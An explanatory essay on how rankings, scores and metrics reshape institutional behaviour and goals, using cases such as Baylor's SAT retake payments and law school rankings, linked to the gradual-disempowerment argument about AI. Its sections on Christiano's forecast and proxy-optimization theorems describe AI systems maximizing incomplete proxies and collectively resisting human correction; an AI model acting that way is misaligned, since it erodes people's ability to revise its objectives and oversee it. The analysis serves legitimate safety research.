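# How rankings, scores and algorithmic management change human goals, and what this implies for gradual disempowerment by AI

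## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A metric is a number used to judge or compare people or institutions, such as a rank, a test score, a star rating or a count of arrests. Schools, hospitals, police forces and delivery drivers all work under metrics and adjust to them. Social scientists use the term reactivity for changes in people's behaviour caused by measuring or evaluating them. Hardly anyone doubts that reactivity exists, but it is much less clear whether metrics also change what people and institutions want. This question has recently become relevant to AI. Some AI researchers argue that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions adopt AI step by step, even if no machine ever seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment, and part of their argument depends on institutions drifting towards whatever brings rewards.

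Baylor University, in Texas, is a small example of an institution pursuing a number instead of the purpose behind it. In 2008 it paid already-admitted students to retake the SAT, a standard US admission test. Students received $300 in campus bookstore credit for retaking it, and $1,000 a year in scholarship money if they gained at least 50 points. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that 861 of roughly 3,000 incoming freshmen collected the credit and 150 won the scholarship. *Baylor's Spending Spree* (2008), a post on the education blog The Quick and the Ed, put the total cost at $408,300, counting only one year of the scholarships. The class's average score rose from 1200 to 1210.

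Colleges use admission tests to decide whom to admit, but Baylor had already admitted the students who retook the SAT. Their new scores could still qualify them for more aid, which a university spokesman said was the whole idea, and 177 of them did qualify for more. The scores could also raise the average that Baylor reported to U.S. News & World Report, which publishes the best-known American college ranking. Baylor ranked 76th, and The EDU Ledger's *Baylor Backs Off Plan Offering Perks to Retake SAT* notes that the university's strategic plan openly stated the hope of rising. The university's own announcement, *Baylor Welcomes Another High-Achieving, Diverse Freshman Class*, gave both the 1210 average and the new ranking. After the student newspaper broke the story, the spokesman conceded that "we goofed".

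Behaviour clearly changed at Baylor, but it is harder to say what anyone wanted. The students presumably wanted $300. The administrators may have wanted a better university and treated the rank as a way to get there, or they may have come to want the rank itself. The 861 retaken tests are consistent with either explanation. The strategic plan does show that Baylor adopted an optimizer-legible end, which is a goal in a form that a ranking, a scoring algorithm or an AI system can read and act on. One example is "rise in the U.S. News ranking", whereas "educate students well" would qualify only once someone had decided which numbers would stand for it.

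### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once a central bank relied on them. The wording people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). She was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

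The harm from optimizing a measure depends on why it differs from the goal. Suppose a school's test average equals its true quality plus luck, with the two independent, normally distributed and equally spread out. A school that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, 1 point better than the mean school, and a school that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Selecting harder on the score widens the gap between score and quality, but it still finds better schools. Selection does damage only if the link between score and quality breaks at the extremes, or if people start working on the score itself. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such mechanisms into types. Its general description covers any metric that people push "to such an extent that further optimization is ineffective or harmful", which includes two quite different outcomes.

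Donald Campbell, a psychologist and one of the founders of programme evaluation, made a broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt that indicator, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore says that this reliance corrupts both the indicator and the activity it measures. The article *Campbell's Law* retells one of his examples, in which superiors judge a police force by the share of crimes it solves. Officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit, in exchange for a plea bargain.

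Campbell applied the same argument to schools. He thought test scores could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but would lose that value and distort teaching once they became its goal. Ravitch (2012), in *What Is Campbell's Law?*, uses the passage to argue against high-stakes testing, which she blames for cheating and a narrower curriculum. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank more supportive of testing, replies that Campbell considered measurement essential and wanted concrete steps to limit manipulation. Fordham's reading seems closer to Campbell's view, since he spent much of his career designing evaluations. His law concerns how heavily decisions rely on an indicator, and is compatible with continuing to measure.

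Neither law is about what people want. Detectives who privately despised the crimes-solved figure could still produce the pattern that Campbell describes.

### The gradual-disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build their case from six claims.

1. Economies, states and other large systems currently serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
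2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did, and push the outcomes further off.
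5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in the rest. A company can turn economic power into favourable laws, and the laws into more economic power.
6. Enough drift, in enough systems at once, would leave humans unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The first claim requires only that present institutions have some alignment that AI could put at risk. Kulveit and colleagues do not contend that these institutions are just or that they satisfy everybody.

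The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which separates explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from what people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting or switching to a competitor. Implicit alignment needs no such effort. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and tolerably content, and a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason not to give the order. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a large society run without it. *Position*, a shorter version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens have a say.

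None of this requires anyone to plan it. Managers, officials and editors each face pressure to replace people with cheaper or better machines, and those who refuse eventually lose their positions to those who don't. A state might try to protect its workers, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend the profits on changing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the loss of influence to be "effectively irreversible". Critics doubt the mechanism. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

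Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is the part of their argument closest to rankings and scores. Until now, a belief, custom or style has survived only if people could understand it and cared to pass it on, which loosely favoured culture that suited human minds. As AI systems write, recommend and summarise more of what circulates, culture is also selected for what AI can understand and transmit. They add in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences. If preferences change along with the culture, asking whether the culture still satisfies them is no longer much of a check.

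AI resembles metrics only in part. A college ranking favours the qualities that fit into its formula. A language model can also process an essay about the college, so AI can handle far more kinds of information than a spreadsheet can.

### Christiano's forecast

Six years earlier, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline centred on measurement. The first half of his post *What failure looks like* (2019), headed "You get what you measure", opens by contrasting persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether he should. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, but a helper can't, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists more such pairs: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life,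 and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing actual control over resources.

In each pair, the first goal is already easier to pursue. In his view, machine learning widens the difference because it can try an enormous number of strategies and learn from the results wherever they can be measured. People will try to use this ability by building proxies for what they care about, but the proxies will stop matching those things. Companies will profit from manipulating consumers rather than from providing value to them. Police forces will reduce complaints by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures.

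That last prediction is nearly the same as Campbell's example, but Christiano also predicts what will happen to attempts to fix the problem. He expects people to notice the trouble for a while, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Then the system grows too complex for people to reason about unaided, so they have to make repairs by trial and error, aiming at some measurable objective. Eventually, attempts at large-scale repair meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time.

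Christiano's forecast assumes that people fail at intent alignment, that is, at building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the comments under the post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, which weakens the analogy with decades of experience with school tests or hospital targets. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the same thread that the story's intermediate stage was stable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximising manipulation on Facebook, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

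### Which parts metric studies can test

Studies of rankings, targets and ratings bear mainly on the fourth of the six claims and on the account of culture. A ranking that rewards a university for something other than good education already rewards the wrong outcome, so researchers can study how the university responds and whether pursuing the ranking harder makes the results worse. They can also study whether legible goals crowd out others in what people talk about, admire and teach. The starting point of Christiano's forecast can be checked in the same way, since he assumes there are "institutional and social dynamics that already favor easily-measured goals".

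These studies cannot test the central claim, that AI will replace human labour and thought and so remove implicit alignment. Baylor was fully staffed by humans when it paid for those tests, as are the schools, hospitals and newsrooms in the research on metrics. The studies also provide little evidence about misalignment spreading between the economy and the state, or about whether the end point would be a catastrophe.

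Evidence about metrics can therefore make parts of the argument more or less credible, but it cannot settle the whole. If institutions full of people drift towards their metrics anyway, then human participation protects less than the second claim suggests. That would make existing bad incentives more worrying and the loss of human labour a slightly less distinctive cause. If institutions do not drift, or people notice and correct them, the argument can still hold, because Kulveit and colleagues expect correction to fail once people have less leverage than they have now.

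### Five responses to a metric

Much writing on metrics fails to distinguish between responses that have quite different implications. The table separates them, using Campbell's police force as an example. The behaviour in the middle column is invented, except for the unrecorded complaints, which come from Campbell.

| Response | In a police force with a crimes-solved target | What would reveal it |
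| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming: raising the metric without improving what it is meant to measure | Officers leave unsolved complaints out of the books | The solved rate rises while surveys of victims show no improvement |
| Shifting effort while goals stay the same | Detectives drop fraud for shoplifting and resent it | They go back to fraud when the target disappears |
| Rewriting official goals | The force's plan names a solved rate as its purpose | Plans, budgets and promotion rules from before and after |
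| Changing who joins and stays | Detectives who like long cases quit, and recruits who like tallies apply | Hiring and exit records, alongside interviews that follow the same officers over time |
| Changing what individuals want | A detective comes to feel that a high rate simply is good police work | She goes on chasing the rate when nobody counts it |

Only the last three are goal drift, a change in what a person wants or an institution officially pursues. Gaming and shifted effort can do great harm, but they serve existing goals, such as keeping a job or protecting a budget. The difference matters for disempowerment because people whose goals haven't changed still have a motive to get rid of a bad metric, while those who have come to want what it measures lack that motive and may defend it.

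Evidence for each kind of drift can mislead researchers. An institution can write a rank into its strategic plan cynically, so a new official goal is weak evidence of what the people who work there think. A change in who joins and stays can transform an institution without anyone in it changing their mind, but two surveys taken ten years apart will make it look as if individuals had changed. Gaming a metric is at most weak evidence against a change in what individuals want. Someone who fudges a number evidently knows that it differs from the thing it measures, but people also cheat for things they badly want.

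A change in what individuals want is the hardest kind to establish. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this change value capture, in which simplified values, usually numbers, take over from a person's richer ones. People may describe such a change in interviews, such as those that sociologists conducted inside ranked law schools, but they don't always report their own motives accurately. The most direct check is a withdrawal test, which removes the metric to see whether behaviour returns to what it was. This test can also mislead, since behaviour that the metric encouraged may persist out of habit, because a second ranking still rewards it, or because nobody believes that the metric has gone for good.

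### Five claims to hold against the evidence

Taken together, the argument and the forecast yield five claims that experience with metrics could support or undermine.

1. Nobody need intend the drift. Kulveit and colleagues require no scheme, only many people responding to local pressures. Cases in which goals shifted although no one in charge wanted them to would support this. Baylor is an awkward example, because its leaders chose the ranking as a goal and published the choice. A deliberate target can have unintended effects, but where managers set out to change what their staff valued, and succeeded, the case is ordinary management and lends the claim little support.

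2. Competition makes refusal costly. In a later exchange, under the post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano put the mechanism this way: measurable goals are easier to pursue, so successful organisations tend to pursue them and outcompete the others. The reply he got was that this holds only where an organisation's success depends on people paying attention to the metrics, and not where it depends on reality. A university lives partly on its reputation, and a bridge-builder has to keep bridges standing. The claim therefore predicts that refusers will lose students, money or staff mostly in fields of the first sort, and an institution that walked away from a ranking there and did fine would count against it.

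3. Goals change as well as behaviour. Christiano's forecast can do without this, since people who keep all their old wishes may still lose the power to act on them. The account of culture needs it much more. Evidence of gaming or shifted effort, however plentiful, is no support here; it takes one of the three kinds of drift, and the strong version of the claim takes a change in what individuals want.

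4. The change is hard to reverse. Christiano gave reasons for expecting this with AI in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). People who have handed enough over to a system more powerful than themselves have no other options, the system could stop them, and nearly all of those doing anything in the world, most of them by then machines, would not want the change undone. None of these conditions holds for a league table. If metrics nevertheless prove hard to remove, the cause must be something more ordinary, such as competition or habit, and AI could add to it. If institutions drop them easily and go back to their old ways, the fear of irreversibility has to rest on what is peculiar to AI.

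5. Stronger optimization with less human participation makes it worse. This is really two claims, and a study that varies one factor says nothing about the other. A bigger bonus for the same teachers strengthens the optimization and leaves the people where they were. Software that takes over a supervisor's judgement removes a person, and may or may not push harder on the number. "Worse" also needs care, given the arithmetic of Goodhart's law: a widening gap between score and quality is compatible with quality still going up. To bear the claim out, a study would have to find that the goal itself suffers as the pressure rises, or that taking people out of the process removes some check that had been holding the number and the purpose together.

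## Theories of how a measure displaces a goal

A measure can displace a goal without any change in what people want. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when standard economic models implied that they should reward output. Their explanation begins with the fact that most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which employers can measure. They applied this to the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that appear in standardized tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the opponents can be right because teachers respond to the money by shifting effort toward what the tests measure.

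### A bonus for one of two tasks

In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks and bears a personal burden that depends on the total. The employer sees only a noisy signal of some of this effort, and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus proportional to the signal. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to a limit and, within it, are willing to divide their time as the employer asks, so they will do some work without a bonus. A bonus for the measured task can get them to work more, but it also shifts their attention to that task. If an hour of work is equally burdensome on every task, even a small bonus leads them to spend all their working hours on the measured one.

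One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail are hard to write into a contract. If a job done without any such care is worthless to the owner, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. This holds even if the builder does not mind financial risk, although economists had usually attributed weak incentives to workers' dislike of risk. But rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when effort on one task makes the other easier. An employer can also split the tasks between two people and reserve strong incentives for the one whose results are easy to measure.

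In an invented example, a worker divides 10 hours between a task her employer measures (x hours) and one he does not (y hours). Her satisfaction is 10 ln x + 10 ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. More time on a task therefore adds satisfaction at a rate of 10 divided by the hours she already spends on it, so the returns diminish. She chooses 5 hours of each, where both rates are 2. Her employer then introduces a bonus worth 3.75 for each measured hour, and she moves to 8 measured hours and 2 unmeasured. At that point measured work adds 1.25 an hour in satisfaction and 3.75 in pay, a total of 5. Unmeasured work also adds 5 an hour, all in satisfaction, so she has no reason to move further. Unlike the builder, she keeps doing some unmeasured work because she cares about it for its own sake.

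She earns 30 in bonuses and loses about 4.5 in satisfaction from the work itself. This leaves her better off, so she takes the money, but she would still prefer to end the scheme, receive the 30 as a flat payment and return to her old timetable.

### The withdrawal test

Holmstrom and Milgrom take the worker's preferences as given, so their model doesn't cover someone who gradually stops caring about the unmeasured task. Suppose that after some years the weights in her satisfaction have become 16 and 4. She would now choose 8 and 2 without the bonus that this split once required, since 16/8 and 4/2 both equal 2. Removing the bonus would therefore show whether her goals had changed, because she would go back to 5 and 5 if they hadn't and stay at 8 and 2 if they had.

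| Weights on measured and unmeasured work | Hours while the bonus lasts | Hours after it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 (goals unchanged) | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| 16 and 4 (goals changed) | 9.3 and 0.7 | 8 and 2 |

In the lower row, if the weights shift while the bonus is still in force, the bonus adds to a stronger taste for the measured task, and she spends about 9.3 hours on it and 0.7 on the other. When the bonus ends, she drops back to 8 hours of measured work. An employer who compared only the weeks before and after the bonus ended would see measured work fall and conclude that she had been doing it for the money. The right comparison is with the 5 hours she chose before the bonus existed, and a study without that baseline can easily miss a change in goals. If she settled at 6.5 and 3.5 hours instead, that would fit weights of 13 and 7, a change half as large.

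Habit or a change of staff could also keep the average at 8 and 2, even if nobody's goals had changed. Real cases in which an organization withdraws a metric are rarely this simple.

### Optimizing a number that leaves something out

The worker's own interest in the unmeasured task keeps her from abandoning it, but a machine whose objective includes only the measured task has no such interest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission becomes ruinous. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and a human's satisfaction rises with each one. The machine maximizes a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum.

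They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents limits on users' attention and interface space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the two measured attributes, revenue and engagement quality, start at 3 each, and the two unmeasured ones, diversity and well-being, start at 6 each, for a total of 18 (the starting values are invented). As optimization moves resources from the unmeasured attributes to the measured ones, the total can at first rise to 20, with all four at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so optimization continues. If the unmeasured attributes can fall to zero, they end there, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and a total of about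 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute a little more to gain something the proxy counts. That minimum may be tolerable. The second, stronger result concerns worlds in which changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to produce such a world. Optimizing any incomplete proxy there eventually drives the human's satisfaction below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

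They also offer two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave the unmentioned attributes as they are, so that gains on a suitably built proxy are real gains. The second is for the human to keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to her in the current state of the world. This works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts, and does not obstruct her when she revises its objective. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual-disempowerment argument is largely a list of reasons to expect people to lose the ability to make such revisions.

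The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem's condition is badly chosen, because a world can satisfy it and still benefit from optimizing the proxy. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy measures only happiness. If both start at 3, optimizing the proxy lowers their total from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can fall only a little before reaching its minimum. The condition also excludes any world with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail there too.

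Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute outside the proxy is currently above its floor and every feasible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The recommender that starts at a total of 18 meets this condition, because the best possible total with no community well-being is about 17.3. Most people would also say that a university with a perfect ranking and the worst possible teaching would be worse than the university as it is. But the theorem does not specify when the decline begins, so schools could raise test scores and teach better for decades without contradicting it.

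Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that adding the missing attributes to a measure may not be enough to fix it. In one of their three settings, the machine's objective includes every attribute that people value and always scores more of each as better, but it may trade them off at different rates than people would. The machine therefore ends up on the frontier where no attribute can rise without another falling. People may detest parts of that frontier, and for any point on it, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome no better. For example, a restaurant system may be scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but under some weightings it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. College rankings usually combine several indicators with fixed weights, so a ranking could include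 everything that matters about a college and still reward a terrible mixture.

In Cross and colleagues' other settings, researchers test how often the machine's values differ from human ones across possible states of the world. If the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, a test that tolerates even one disagreement can accept a catastrophic proxy, meaning one that leads to the worst state as optimization power grows without limit. Their example is a railway junction with two switches. The machine's values match people's for three of the four combinations of switch positions, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, which makes the trains collide. In a continuous world no such test is strict enough, because the disagreement can be confined to an arbitrarily small region around the worst state.

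These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural". A magazine designing a college ranking, for example, is unlikely to produce a formula that is right about every college except the worst imaginable one. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimization, for instance with quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best.

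*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a result closer to what people do with metrics. In its example, an agent can stay in an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards a goal worth M, but the reward function mistakenly gives that state a value of its own, one twentieth of M. If M is large and the other parameters are suitably chosen, the best policy under the mistaken rewards is never to leave the intermediate state. Reaching the goal brings M but commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is lower than if it had stayed. The example is built to produce this outcome, though the error in the reward function is small.

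### Value capture

In all these models, the human's values stay fixed while the world moves away from them. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how the values themselves can change. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, then enters a setting that presents some value in explicit form, typically simplified, standardized or quantified. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the area it concerns. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reports that Nguyen defined value capture in much the same way on a podcast around the release of his book *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*.

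A relative of Nguyen's planned a European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it meant too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they decided walking mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear number for steps but no comparable measure for an evening with friends.

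Nguyen's preprint attributes such cases to the "competitive advantage" of crisp values in private reasoning and public justification. In private, crisp values have an advantage partly because they seem more credible. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they can process easily, even when the only difference is a more legible font, and Nguyen suggests that the familiarity of numbers has the same effect. Crisp values are also pleasant, for the same reason that games are restful. Players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing, and a metric brings some of that relief into ordinary life.

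A metric is easy to defend to strangers. An applicant who picks a law school by its rank has much less to explain than one who picks it because the place felt right. Nguyen draws here on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that numbers are easy to use far from where they were produced because their makers have stripped out the context. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. It was a smaller area in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how large. A distant official can administer acres, but he can't tell from the acreage whether a family can live on the land.

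Groups are vulnerable as well. A department may agree that it cares most about curiosity, then make its daily decisions by whatever figures are at hand. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Nguyen recalls going through his university's metrics, such as graduation speed and grade averages, with a technology ethics class. He pointed out that he had an incentive to raise his students' grades and could do so by setting an easier test. One student remarked that the metrics failed to capture learning, as well as virtue and community.

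People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel better in her body may chase step counts for a few months, then ask whether she is actually happier and moving more easily, and change or drop the target if she isn't. She still judges the target by her richer idea of health. Nguyen also describes application capture, in which people's stated values stay the same but they use a metric to apply them. An academic still sincerely says that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges each of her articles by its citations and the rank of the journal. Asking about her values would not reveal the problem. Accounting researchers study a closely related effect called surrogation, in which people lose sight of a goal and treat its measure as the goal.

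The withdrawal test can miss capture too. Nguyen suggests that a device like the Fitbit may become part of a person's "extended value system", which depends on technology outside the person. If the wristbands had broken, the two friends might have gone to the opera. In the worked example they would have returned to 5 and 5, although nobody had been paying them to walk. It therefore helps to remove the reward and the number separately. If behaviour stays the same when the reward is removed but the number is still displayed, people are probably responding to the number itself.

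Nguyen cites a case of roughly this kind from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with long warnings about how crude it was. The UN attached no concrete rewards to the ranking, yet governments became intensely interested in moving up. But prestige is a reward of sorts, so the case only suggests capture.

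If capture is common, it also weakens the remedies for bad proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy requires a human to recognise which attributes currently matter most. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimization when things seem to be getting worse overall, even if nobody can say by how much. Both remedies require someone who can judge better and worse without relying on the proxy.

### Autonomy and fit

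In the abstract of his article, Nguyen says that in capture we outsource "a core process of our autonomy and self-governance", namely our continuing deliberation over what exactly we value. But in a footnote he calls the autonomy argument the one he is "most undecided about". An earlier version of the paper relied on it, and he gave that version up after reading work on relational autonomy, especially by feminist critics of idealized pictures of the self-governing individual. Even the most autonomous people get many of their values from others, which makes it hard to say what autonomy requires.

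Nguyen's own objection to losing fine control over one's values is that the resulting values fit badly and make for a worse life. People discover which version of a value suits them by living with it and noticing whether they are absorbed or bored, a process that the philosopher Elijah Millgram calls practical induction. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance along the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, aiming to move with delicacy and control, and came home happy. Nobody can adjust an institutional metric in this way, because an institution, even a well-meaning charity, needs its figures to mean the same thing in every office. Nguyen compares adopting such a metric to accepting a software licence, which a user can only accept or reject as a whole.

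### Objections to value capture

Nguyen accepts that everybody gets values from outside, from parents, teachers, religions and friends. He thinks value capture is different because people don't go on to adapt the values to their own lives. A friend taught him to love jazz, for example, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if his taste had still matched hers ten years later. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits capture to cases in which people do not adapt, so we should expect captured people to have poorly tailored values. The climbing scale is also a public metric, but by his definition it did not capture him, because he stopped using it once it made him unhappy. How often people who adopt a metric fail to adapt or abandon it is an empirical question. Nguyen thinks this happens a lot, and his main evidence is sociological research on law school rankings.

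People may also welcome the change. Many buy step counters and language apps because they expect the score to get them to do what they had already decided to do. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends gamification by arguing that it can make monotonous tasks fun. John Owens and Alan Cribb, whose study of Fitbits Nguyen discusses, think that such devices may help people deliberate but do nothing about the social inequalities that stop people from acting on their decisions. Nguyen answers that consenting to a value does not make it suit the person any better.

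That is true, but anyone who makes the argument from fit must then accept the opposite case too. If someone thrives on step counts, and still thinks so after reflection, the argument gives no reason to say that capture has harmed her. An objector would have to claim that shaping one's own values is good in itself, and Nguyen is undecided on that claim. The step counter's endorsement counts for less if she judges how well she is doing by the count, but she can notice sore knees and boredom without a device.

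Shared measures also have uses that private values lack. Neth replies to Nguyen that distortion alone does not show that proxies are bad on balance, because although proxies distort values by definition, they also let people decide when their real values are too complicated to measure. Nguyen treats capture as a trade-off that is sometimes worth making. Cutting carbon emissions and vaccinating a population both go better with a precise common target.

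Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalized example from his own university, where humanities staff organised against budget cuts. They agreed to demand 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Creativity and variety of intellectual interests dropped off the list because nobody could track them over the years. Nguyen calls this value swamping. It differs from value capture because the people affected helped write the standard. He proposes "value federalism", modelled on law, in which some values should be set at the largest scale, with standard measures, and others should stay with small communities or individuals.

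Federalism addresses the need for cooperation better than the need for accountability. Outsiders often want a standard measure because they do not trust the people doing the work. A hospital department that defines good care for itself may choose a definition that suits its staff, and patients seldom know enough to object. A published death rate gives them evidence to challenge the department, and doctors may have been using some of the context it leaves out as an excuse. Nguyen's distinction between a tool and a captured value allows for this, since patients and inspectors can use the figure without anyone in the department adopting it as a value. It is less clear that the staff can avoid adopting it for years while their budgets and promotions depend on it.

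## Interviews inside ranked law schools

Nguyen's main evidence for value capture comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who in 2001 began studying American law schools and their U.S. News ranking. From 1992 the magazine ranked every accredited law school, whereas in other professional fields it ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools. No other law school ranking was similarly influential. The annual ranking began only in 1990, so long-serving staff could still remember working without it.

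Espeland and Sauder's best-known article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), draws on 136 interviews with people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. They interviewed in two waves and visited seven schools, where they could talk to people in several offices of the same institution. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland 2007), a fuller account for the Law School Admission Council, reports 140 interviews averaging 45 minutes, plus brief interviews with 93 prospective students and longer ones with 30 business school administrators. By the time of their 2016 book, the total exceeded 200.

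All of this is self-reported, and deans had reasons to present themselves as reluctant, since it is more comfortable to say that a magazine forced a school to cut aid for poor students than that the dean chose to. Espeland also recalls in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) that some schools refused to take part. The Council that funded the research also runs the law school admission test (LSAT), and every year it sent people registering for the test a letter criticizing the rankings. In 2003, 178 of 186 deans signed that letter. A dean who told the interviewers that he despised the rankings was therefore saying what nearly all his peers had said in public, so his scepticism needs as much caution as anything else he reported.

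### How a rank makes itself true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true because people act on it. If U.S. News accidentally ranks a school too low, the school may decline until it matches its rank. Espeland and Sauder describe four ways this can happen.

Rankings affect law schools partly through applicants. An administrator whose school had fallen from the second tier to the third described "a vicious cycle" in which students asked why they should come to a third-tier school and employers asked why they should hire from one. The school ended up with weaker students, which threatened its next ranking.

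Reputation surveys are a second way that rankings may reinforce themselves. In 2003 they made up 40% of the formula, 25% from academics and 15% from practitioners. Hardly anyone knows 180 law schools at first hand, so respondents may rely on their memory of last year's ranking, and their answers then seem to confirm it. However, Richard Schmalbeck, a law professor, found in 2001 that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the following year's survey, which weakens the case for this effect.

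Third, rankings affect how much money a school gets. One dean said that law faculties dismiss the rankings as "a bunch of hooey" until their school drops. Then the trustees ask why they should give the school more money, the alumni hesitate to donate, and the school gets worse because it has less to spend.

Finally, schools reshape themselves to fit the ranking formula, spending more on what it counts and less on what it leaves out. After some years, they really do differ in the ways it measures. *Engines of Anxiety* (Espeland and Sauder, 2016) reports that competing law schools grew more alike and less accessible to non-traditional students.

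### Admissions data for 1996 to 2003

Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter*, tested the first of these mechanisms with admissions figures instead of interviews. They compared each school with itself over several years, so lasting advantages, such as a famous tax programme, could not explain the results. They also controlled for school size and national swings in applications. The table gives their estimates for the 50 or so schools with a numerical rank.

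| Outcome | One place higher | Ten places higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications received | about 19 more | about 186 more |
| Share of applicants scoring 160 or above on the LSAT | 0.13 points higher | 1.3 points higher |
| Share of applicants accepted | 0.2 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Share of accepted students who enrol | 0.18 points higher | 1.8 points higher |

For a school with 1,900 applicants, 19 more is an increase of 1%. But schools often moved by more than one place, and about 68% of the numerically ranked schools changed rank in a given year. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd between the 1996 and 1997 rankings. Its applications then fell by nearly 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, while the average top-tier school lost 9%. It also received 170 fewer applications from people scoring 160 or above on the LSAT, though part of that loss reflects the national decline.

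The effects were less consistent among lower-ranked schools. U.S. News sorted the remaining schools into three tiers without numerical ranks, and the total number of applications did not differ significantly between those tiers, though second-tier schools attracted a somewhat higher share of top scorers than fourth-tier schools. Rank had little effect on tuition at any level.

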